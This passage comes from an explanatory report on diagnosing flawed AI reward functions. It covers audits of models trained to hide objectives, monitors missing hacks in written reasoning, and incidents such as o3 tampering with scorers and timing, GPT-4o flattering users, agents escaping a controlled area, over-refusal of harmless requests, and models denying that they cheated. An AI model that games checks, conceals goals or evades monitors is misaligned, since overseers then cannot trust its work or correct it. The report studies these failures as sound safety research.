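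They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. This works in the original grid because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. To check, they made images that the grid would never produce. When they deleted the goal, the network gave almost 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it gave almost 0. With many goals, its output was negative.

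Michaud and colleagues then trained agents in a new grid with a goal in each corner. The learned reward was now about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, while the true reward was 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on either reward still earned almost the same amount of true reward, because reaching a goal was the best thing to do under both, which makes this a case of partial identifiability.

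The two rewards would favor different behavior in a grid with an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing under the true reward. An engineer who had watched only the successful agents would have had no warning of this failure.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Sometimes an engineer cannot query the reward model, because another company trained the language model and released only the trained model. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) reconstructs a reward from the answers a model gives before and after training.

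Their method relies on a standard result about training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If P₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and P₁(y) its probability afterward, the best policy satisfies

P₁(y) = P₀(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward of an answer is therefore β log(P₁ ÷ P₀), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt.

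Suppose a model originally gives a long answer to some question 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, and after training it gives each half the time. With β = 1, the long answer's reward exceeds the short one's by

log(0.5 ÷ 0.2) − log(0.5 ÷ 0.8) = 0.92 + 0.47 = 1.39.

Someone who saw only the trained model would think it tended toward neither long nor short answers. The evidence that training favored long answers comes from comparing it with the earlier model.

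A language model can give far too many answers to calculate Z, so Beigi and colleagues train a neural network to tell the trained model's answers from the earlier model's. The network sees five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the earlier model, and must pick out the trained model's. It scores each answer, and its probability of picking an answer is the exponential of that answer's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all five scores, so Z cancels. If the trained model's answer is long and the other four are short, scores of 1.39 for the long answer and 0 for each short one give the long answer a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 50%, compared with 20% for a blind guess. After the network has trained on about 50,000 such comparisons, its scores serve as the reconstructed reward.

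Because of the unknown constant for each prompt, no reconstruction can detect a bonus that every answer to a prompt receives. If a reward model gives every answer about tax two extra points, for example, the trained model behaves exactly as it would without them.

### Splitting the reward into features

The reconstructed reward is another neural network, which is no easier to read than the original. To break it down, Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on its last internal layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the numbers in a layer as a combination of features from a large dictionary, using only a few for any one answer. Because the network's last step is a weighted sum, the reward also becomes a sum over features:

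R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the answer and ωᵢ is its weight.

The researchers then need hacked examples, which are answers that score well but that people have identified as bad. They take each feature's average contribution to the reward on these examples, subtract its average contribution on ordinary answers, and divide by its standard deviation on ordinary answers. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on the hacked examples and the result is above 2.

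| Feature (invented figures) | Ordinary average | Standard deviation | Average on hacked examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Adds caveats | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5, flagged |

The first feature contributes more than the second to the hacked answers' scores, but it does so for every answer. Only the caveats are unusually prominent when the model is hacking.

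This rule misses exploits that are spread thinly over many features. Suppose ten features each contribute, on average, one standard deviation more than usual across 100 hacked examples. The standard error of each average is a tenth of a standard deviation, so these shifts are very unlikely to be chance. Yet none of the ten features reaches the threshold, even if together they account for most of the inflated reward.

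### How well the reconstruction works

Beigi and colleagues trained a small language model on each of five public reward models, then reconstructed the rewards without using the reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real scores, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Given two answers, the reconstructed and real rewards ranked the same one higher 83.8% to 87.8% of the time. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards produced answers similar to the original models' answers. When GPT-4 compared them head to head, it preferred the new models' answers 45.8% to 49.2% of the time.

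That is impressive for a method that uses only answers, but it leaves disagreement on about one pair in seven. An omission or exploit that matters in only a few situations could easily fall among those pairs.

For a model that had learned to write overly long answers, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19 features. Penalizing those features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model became slightly better at refusing harmful ones.

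In both cases, however, the researchers already knew what was wrong. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of hacking, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on hacks nobody has anticipated. Given a collection of overly long answers, it can distinguish padding from restatement. This usefully refines a diagnosis, but engineers need some other way to discover that they should collect long answers in the first place.

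Like other inferences that assume optimal behavior, the reconstruction can also mistake an accidental habit for something the reward favored.

### Describing a reward in plain words

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) present Obj-Disco, a method that builds a short list of objectives, such as "increase response length", one at a time and gives each a weight. It needs the reward scores and several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, but it doesn't need examples of hacking.

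1. Predict the reward scores from the objectives found so far. Out of 100 randomly chosen prompts, keep the 25 where the predictions are worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask it to propose objectives that describe the changes.
3. Have another language model score answers on each proposed objective, and select the one that most improves the prediction of the reward.
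4. Keep it only if different language models give similar scores when they apply its description, and if the average score follows a smooth trend over training.
5. Repeat until the list reaches the length the user chose.

The residuals in the first step come from the reward score rather than people's judgments, so a large residual shows a gap in the engineers' description of the reward, not in the reward itself.

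Chen and colleagues tested Obj-Disco on rewards they had built from three known objectives. They trained one model on the real reward and another on the list Obj-Disco produced, then compared how much of the real reward each earned. The second model consistently earned more than 90% as much as the first. The same was true when they used several public reward models. Two simpler methods were less consistent.

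The 90% is easier to reach than it sounds, because an untrained model already earns some reward. If it earns 0.6 and full training raises that to 0.8, a list that didn't improve the model at all would score 75%. A list can also score well by naming something that tends to occur with the real objective, such as length when the real objective is detail.

### Finding an unwanted incentive

In a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues used a public reward model designed to promote helpfulness and trained a language model on it with prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. In one run, Obj-Disco produced this list:

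| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| More specific and clearer practical advice | 0.35 |
| Longer responses | 0.27 |
| More permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |

The third objective suggests what the reward omits, because it gives credit for helping with a crime and has nothing to offset it. But the list doesn't mark that objective as a problem, and someone building a research tool for criminologists might have wanted it. The researchers used another language model to judge which objectives were misaligned and checked the trained model's answers by hand.

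Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, so an engineer who ran it once would have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem. Asking a language model to list all the objectives at once never found it. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 candidate objectives found it in 44.1% of runs, but with so few runs, the difference from Obj-Disco could easily be chance. Saving intermediate checkpoints seems to help, since the full method found the misaligned behavior in three of four trials and a version that used only the first and last checkpoints found it in one.

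People had trouble recognizing the objectives from examples. Chen and colleagues showed 20 participants sets of answers from successive checkpoints and asked which of four objectives explained the trend. Participants were right 39.9% of the time with examples that the method had chosen to be clear and varied, compared with 25.5% with random examples and 25% for guessing. An engineer who reads transcripts and tries to name the incentive has a harder task, because there is no list to choose from.

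### Audits of a hidden objective

Researchers can also train a model with a known objective, hide that objective from investigators, and test whether they can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model invented documents about flaws in the reward models used for training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and not to confess. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that because the flaws were fictional, outside reviewers cannot detect them from the model's outputs alone. A slightly odd recommendation looks like a matter of taste unless the reviewer knows the model was taught that such recommendations are rewarded.

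Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that got around the model's training to conceal the objective. Because only one team had restricted access, its failure could reflect a difference in skill rather than access. The result is still what the theory predicts, because the training documents named flaws that conversations could show only through their effects.

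The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Anyone who inferred the reward from its behavior would therefore have listed incentives that did not exist.

People can play such a game only once, so Anthropic built AI agents to repeat it. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. Success again depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, their success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

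### Audits in 2026

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) expanded the exercise to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They used two training methods to plant 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and two further methods to discourage confessions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

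| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many of the model's predictions of what a user would write | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already chosen | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after an internal adjustment toward honesty | 22.3% |

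In the last row, the adjustment often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time pursuing them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) addresses a similar problem in its instructions to an AI auditor, which explain that under some prompts, a model with nothing planted in it will still invent a goal. Invented goals are usually generic and change from one answer to the next, whereas a model with a real planted behavior tends to name the same specific one repeatedly.

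Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviors in the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behavior. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained with a stronger method of discouraging confessions, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that acquired an unwanted objective by accident.

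The agent often failed to identify the planted behavior even when it had good evidence. One such behavior was writing programs that simply contained the expected answers to the tests. An interpretability tool revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became much more peppy as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described the rising enthusiasm but mistook it for sycophancy. Such evidence makes it fairly easy to check a hypothesis, but only after someone has thought of the right one.

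In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and asked an auditor to tell them apart from two benign ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts per audit setting but exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost in its overall summary among many cases of milder misbehavior. Engineers therefore have good reason to read the worst cases as well as the averages.

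In both of these 2026 audits, the researchers planted the behavior by training the model to imitate documents or conversations, without using a faulty reward. The results therefore measure how often an investigator can discover an unwanted behavior. Neither audit tested whether an investigator could trace that behavior to a reward.

### What written reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be excellent evidence, because it may describe a trick that isn't visible in the final answer. The detectors built by Belenky and colleagues caught far fewer hacks without access to the reasoning.

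However, Yan and Hewitt found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) that a faulty reward can make a model's reasoning uninformative. They trained three language models on three tasks, using a correct reward for one copy of each model and a faulty reward for another.

| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the faulty reward favored |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit |
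| Judging | Scores for two equally good answers, one by Gemini and one by Claude | A higher score for Gemini's |
| Coding | A correct program | A program that passed some tests and failed others |

By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards hacked in 87% of runs on average. A second language model, the monitor, then read the prompt, a statement of the task's purpose and the written reasoning, but not the answer. It flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. On the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". When the reasoning included a draft of the program, the monitor could check the draft and did better.

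Yan and Hewitt rewarded the models only for their answers, so a model could learn to produce the rewarded answer while still discussing the task in its prompt. They did not train the models to hide anything. The problem also appeared when they removed the word limit from the prompt, so it does not require an open contradiction between the instructions and the reward.

These rewards were unusually perverse, and anyone who counted the words in the answers would have caught the first hack at once. The result is more worrying when a reward leaves out a value that nobody has thought to check. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a trick, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

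Yan and Hewitt also used a better source of evidence, the answers and rewards they had saved throughout training. They selected the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and a language model read these and proposed eight descriptions of what the reward favored. The researchers then added each description to the prompt of an untrained model and kept the one that raised its reward the most. This test is sensible because a description that merely sounds plausible will not help an untrained model score well. For the judging task, the method produced the description that the reward favored Gemini's response regardless of quality.

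The researchers then trained new models with that description in half of the prompts, and the monitor caught 85% of hacks on average. The faulty objective now appeared openly in the reasoning, but because the researchers had supplied the words. This helps someone who monitors the model later, but it adds little to the description that an engineer diagnosing the reward would already have.

### When the reward ignores a value

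All of these methods look for something that training encouraged. Suppose a company trains a model to answer health questions and wants the answers to mention when a symptom needs a doctor. The reward model gives higher scores to detailed answers, whether or not they include that advice. During training, the answers become more detailed and include the advice less often.

Beigi and colleagues' method compares the answers before and after training. If the reconstruction is accurate, it attributes the change to detail and gives the advice a weight of zero, because equally detailed answers earn the same reward whether or not they include the advice. As with the robot's flower beds and manhole covers, nothing distinguishes that zero from the harmless zeros. The search for hacked features then skips the advice, since it flags only features that raise the reward. Obj-Disco also misses the advice,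 because once "more detail" is on its list, the list fully explains the reward scores and leaves no residual to investigate.

An imperfect reconstruction might give the advice a negative weight, because the advice declined while the reward rose. The engineers would then be right to examine the advice, but they might look for a penalty that the reward model does not contain.

The engineers can test this by writing pairs of answers that are identical except that only one advises seeing a doctor, and scoring both with the reward model. If the scores barely differ across many pairs, the reward omits the value of that advice. The test takes little work and doesn't require reconstructing the reward function, but the engineers have to think of checking for that advice first.

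## What investigations of real incidents concluded

Investigators of a real incident don't know the correct cause in advance, as researchers do when they plant a fault, so they can only publish the cause they believe in and whatever evidence they have. That evidence varies considerably across six well-documented incidents, from a racing game in 2016 to the repeated appearance of goblins in 2026. In at least five of them, the designers already wanted what the reward function left out.

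### A racing boat in a lagoon

In the most famous case, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

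The researchers concluded that they had wrongly assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Their evidence was that the boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally. This comparison, the same one used in Ng's Optimization Verification test, rules out poor optimization. The researchers suggested that human demonstrations or a little human feedback might have prevented the circling, but they reported no retraining, so the post doesn't show whether acting on their diagnosis would have stopped it.

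Other researchers have explained the same circling differently. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to help an agent learn to reach the real goal, and says these points changed which policy was best. On this account, the designers should have fixed the existing points. If the points had followed the formula for potential-based shaping, they would have canceled out over a closed loop, and the boat would have gained nothing by circling. Dharna and colleagues emphasize the layout of the game and doubt that the agent would have circled forever without the lagoon. The published facts are consistent with a missing reward for finishing, a badly designed reward for targets, or a course layout that happened to allow circling, and each would need a different repair.

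### Shields and boundaries in StarCraft

Dharna and colleagues also collected two first-hand accounts of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II. Each soldier in a small army learns separately but has to coordinate with the others to defeat an enemy. To speed up learning, the designers rewarded damage to the enemy's hit points or shields. But the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the trained soldiers passed up chances to kill Protoss enemies, let the enemies' shields recover and then damaged them again.

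Samvelyan blames the reward, but that leaves open what was wrong with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it at once earns 150, while draining its shield ten times earns 500. The reward may have omitted victory, but adding a bonus of 200 for each kill would not end the stalling, because the soldiers could still drain the shield ten times before collecting the bonus. Or the reward may have counted the damage the soldiers did without subtracting what grew back. With that subtraction, each cycle of draining and regrowth would earn nothing, and the designers wouldn't need a new term. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit, but not how.

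Jakob Foerster describes a second exploit. The reward was rising, and the team thought the soldiers were learning to win. When they watched some battles, they found that the soldiers had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's own computer player, which is fairly good, then took over the fighting. The designers changed the boundary to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues class the exploit as a weakness in the environment, but note that they would have classed it as a flawed reward if the designers had penalized the handoff instead. An omitted value explains the exploit equally well, since the reward counted victories regardless of which program won them.

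The accounts disagree about which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the soldiers escaped the boundary after the designers had patched the shield problem. Foerster places the escape in the first experiments, which had no shaping reward. If Foerster is right, the patch can't have caused the escape. Seven years later, the published accounts still don't settle the order.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon

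Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of Pokémon Red, a game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything significant. Whidden therefore rewarded novelty. The program stored shrunken images of the screen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed from all of them by more than a set threshold.

This worked until the agent got outdoors. It then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden studied the spot, concluded that the animations were the cause and raised the threshold. The agent then explored the rest of the map.

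That is better evidence than the boat case offers, because one change aimed at the suspected cause ended the behavior. But it doesn't prove that the reward favored staying in town, since Whidden's account gives no scores for staying or traveling. Traveling might have earned more novelty reward in the long run, and the agent might never have gone far enough to receive it, like Jueng's agent in the pit worth 5. Raising the threshold would have ended the behavior in either case, because it removed the easy reward nearby.

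The repair also didn't add progress in the game to the reward. The agent was still rewarded for seeing unfamiliar screens, so a place with livelier animations could have trapped it again.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

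The reward combined many signals, such as measures of an answer's correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, which describes a reward that omitted users' longer-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In this account, the reward already covered the problem but gave it the wrong weight. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called the first post "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good outage post-mortem.

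Changes that are harmless separately can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If one new signal gets 20% of the total weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If both new signals get 20% each, the difference becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the flattering answer wins, which testing each change separately would not have revealed.

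The second post describes in detail how the company trains and reviews its models, but it offers only what it calls an early assessment of the cause and reports no experiment that separates the changes. Restoring the old version ended the behavior but undid every change at once, so it couldn't show which one was responsible. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The published facts are consistent with memory having mattered more than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

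The evidence about why nobody stopped the release is much stronger. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But no pre-launch evaluation measured sycophancy, the results of the existing evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company has since said that it will add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and let behavior problems block a launch.

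### Models that attacked their own tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a different problem while measuring how well they write software. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined the test for equality so that any answer would count as correct.

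METR could not see the reward behind this behavior, so it inferred the reward from the behavior itself. METR notes in a footnote that its own scores play no part in training. It infers that o3 was rewarded for cheating during training, learned to cheat, and carried the habit over to tests that resembled the training tasks.

There is fairly good evidence that o3 had not simply misunderstood. When METR asked whether the plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, it consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces some of the results. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the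 original wording, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the increase could be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem.

On HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, at over 30% of runs. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have led o3 to consider bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different.

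These counts are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another language model read the transcripts. In a trial on an older Claude model, the language model reading transcripts found four cheating runs, and inspecting high scores revealed three, two of which were among those four. If the two methods miss runs independently, a standard estimate of the true total is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five runs.

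METR raises the possibility that models may treat its tests as puzzles in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. If so, they would be misreading the situation rather than showing a preference for cheating. But o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the task claimed to help scientists with research that had real consequences. This is some evidence against the explanation, although METR concedes that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived.

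METR removed the successful cheats it found from its published scores, but it could not change how the models were trained. It advised developers to close the loopholes they find rather than punish a model for getting caught, which may only teach it to cheat less visibly.

### Goblins

Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company's post-mortem, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces the habit to training for a personality setting called "Nerdy". According to MIRI's summary, the reward model for that training gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures than to similar outputs that did not. Models learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train new models, which spread the habit.

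Comparing scores for similar outputs with and without a creature gives the most direct evidence about a reward in any of the six cases. It isn't conclusive, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. If the reward model gave higher scores to playfulness in general, and engineers removed only its preference for goblins, the models might start mentioning some other playful subject, such as pirates. The reuse of outputs as training data also complicates the diagnosis, because a later model could have picked up goblins by imitating that text even if its own reward didn't favor them.

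OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and cleaned up the reward and the training data for its next model. Meanwhile, it told its coding tool Codex never to mention goblins, or certain other animals and creatures, unless they were clearly relevant. That instruction may have kept goblins out of users' code, but its success would not be evidence of where they came from. Testing the diagnosis would require observing how a model trained on the cleaned-up data behaves without the instruction.

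### What the designers already knew

Designers in this sample more often learned that they had failed to measure or enforce something they already cared about than that they cared about something they had never considered.

| Case | Value at stake | Sign that the designers already held it | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Finishing the race | They chose the game to test racing | A check that the score tracked finishing |
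| StarCraft | Armies that learn to win battles themselves | This was the purpose of the benchmark | A measure of lasting damage, and a boundary that held |
| Pokémon | Exploring the map | This was the purpose of the reward | A measure of novelty that ignored animations |
| GPT-4o | Candor | The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | An evaluation of sycophancy before launch |
| o3 | Doing the task as the user intended | Developers also train models to follow instructions | Scoring that a cheat could not pass, if METR is right about training |
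| Goblins | Variety in the models' language | None before the habit spread | Anyone who had thought of it |

Only the goblin incident plausibly led the designers to discover a value they held. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem was repetition, and a reward that scores each answer separately cannot account for the same joke appearing in the previous hundred answers. Still, one could reasonably argue that OpenAI had always wanted varied prose and had never had occasion to say so.

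In the three games, the designers learned facts about the world, namely that targets reappear, shields grow back and flowers move. Another story from Dharna and colleagues is an especially clear example. Batra and colleagues were looking for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move, and they removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low. They had assumed that the robot could not move forward without its feet touching the ground, but it fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips with its feet in the air. This showed Batra and colleagues that they had been wrong about what was possible, but it revealed nothing new about what they wanted.

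Sometimes one person on a project knows what the reward should include and another person writes it. Researchers trained a controller for an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland and found that it could hold the plasma steady in a way some of the physicists had thought impossible. But it did so with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the work, recalls that the physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils and got stable plasma without the strain. Any of the physicists could have named the missing constraint beforehand, but it would have seemed too obvious to mention. Showing the behavior to the people who run the equipment is therefore a good way to look for an omitted value, because they may object within minutes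 to something the reward's author would never notice.

The evidence for the five-to-one tally is weaker than the table suggests. The Model Spec is the only document written before the incident that names the value. For the games, the main evidence is the designers' own description of their goal, written after the system had failed to achieve it. It is easy to say that everyone had wanted the boat to finish after it has been filmed going in circles.

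### How an incident gets into print

Dharna and colleagues report that they gathered their 26 stories by writing to researchers and posting on social media. They asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially cases that people might see as unsafe, and gave a sample story to show the level of surprise they wanted. This method is good for finding out what can happen, but it is a poor guide to what usually happens, because it would probably miss a reward that made a delivery service slightly worse for everyone without surprising anyone.

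Selection also affects the count of known and unknown values. People write up an incident only if somebody objects, and they object most readily when a system violates a value they already recognize, so harm to something nobody has thought about goes unreported. Few published cases revealed a new value, which may mean that reward functions rarely omit unrecognized values, or that most such omissions are still undiscovered.

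*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted them into categories, labeling only 6.0% "reward hacking" and 43.4% "overeagerness". No real damage occurred in 40.7% of the reports. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can rarely see the reward that shaped a model, so the labels are guesses based on behavior.

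Retellings of these incidents introduce small errors. For example, Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, although OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training agents. That error is harmless, but the disagreement over the order of the StarCraft exploits matters, and outsiders can't resolve it without the original training records.

With commercial models, the company often has the only records. No outsider can rerun the GPT-4o update with the thumbs signal removed. To check whether o3's private reasoning mentioned cheating, METR had to send OpenAI a detection program to run on 2,752 earlier requests. OpenAI sent back only 25 cases, the 15 most suspicious and 10 chosen at random. The reasoning in the flagged cases matched the cheating.

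Companies also decide when to explain themselves. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, OpenAI published its goblin post after outsiders had found the ban on creatures in Codex and the press had begun asking about it. The explanation may be entirely correct, but it came from the party with the most to gain from a tidy explanation, and it concerned an unusually endearing fault.

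### What a cheating rate leaves out

Systematic tests avoid some of these problems, because the tester chooses the tasks before seeing the results. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

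*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also vary widely among models from the same company. On Gray Swan's figures, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Cheating is therefore not an unavoidable result of training large models on rewards.

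The high figures don't measure how bad each model's training reward was, because different patterns of cheating can produce the same score. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8.0% if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first pattern would suggest a specific loophole and the second a general tendency, and an engineer would look for their causes in different places.

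The test also counts different kinds of failure together. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is much closer to the delivery robot driving over the flower bed than to o3 rewriting a test. It suggests that something was missing from what the agent treated as a good result, whereas o3's rewrite suggests that the scoring program was vulnerable.

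Cheating can also become far more common without any change to the reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When that record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. An investigator who knew only the 33% and 94% rates might well have guessed that they came from models with very different training.

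Models can also generalize differently from the same training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce cheating on purpose, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than the researchers expected. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models extended the cheating to other coding problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did. A low rate of cheating may therefore reflect a model that does not generalize the cheating it learns, even if its reward function was as faulty as those of other models.

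*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in the summer of 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This result can be consistent with a cheating rate as low as 0.8%, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs and a 98% chance in 500.

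The reluctance to admit cheating is a bigger problem for anyone trying to find a cause. In 2025, METR could read o3's intentions in its output because o3 described its tricks openly. METR warned that if such blatant cheating disappeared, people would need to look harder before concluding that developers had fixed it. A detected cheating rate near zero could result from a repaired reward or from training that had taught the model to cheat only where the test could not detect it.

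## Testing a diagnosis by changing the reward

If a reward function omits a value, adding a term for that value and retraining the system should end the unwanted behavior. Engineers can therefore test a diagnosis by making that change. They should also check that the behavior is absent in situations they didn't use to make the diagnosis, and that the system hasn't replaced the old exploit with a new one. Engineers need both checks because many changes based on a wrong diagnosis will also end the original behavior.

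### A wrong patch that works

Suppose the engineers decide that the delivery robot's reward failed to account for disturbing the person indoors, and they add a penalty of 3 for passing an occupied window. The total penalty is now 5 for the shortcut and still 4 for the detour, so the retrained robot takes the detour and the owner stops complaining. But the owner had objected to the robot driving over the flowers, not to it passing the window. At the next site, the flower bed is far from any building, so the new penalty doesn't apply, and the robot again drives over the flowers to save two paved cells.

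A penalty above 2 on anything that the shortcut has and the detour lacks would also have ended the behavior. For example, if the shortcut includes a left turn and the detour doesn't, the engineers could have penalized left turns. Ending the behavior at the first site therefore rules out only features that don't differ between the two routes, such as gravel.

### The test step by step

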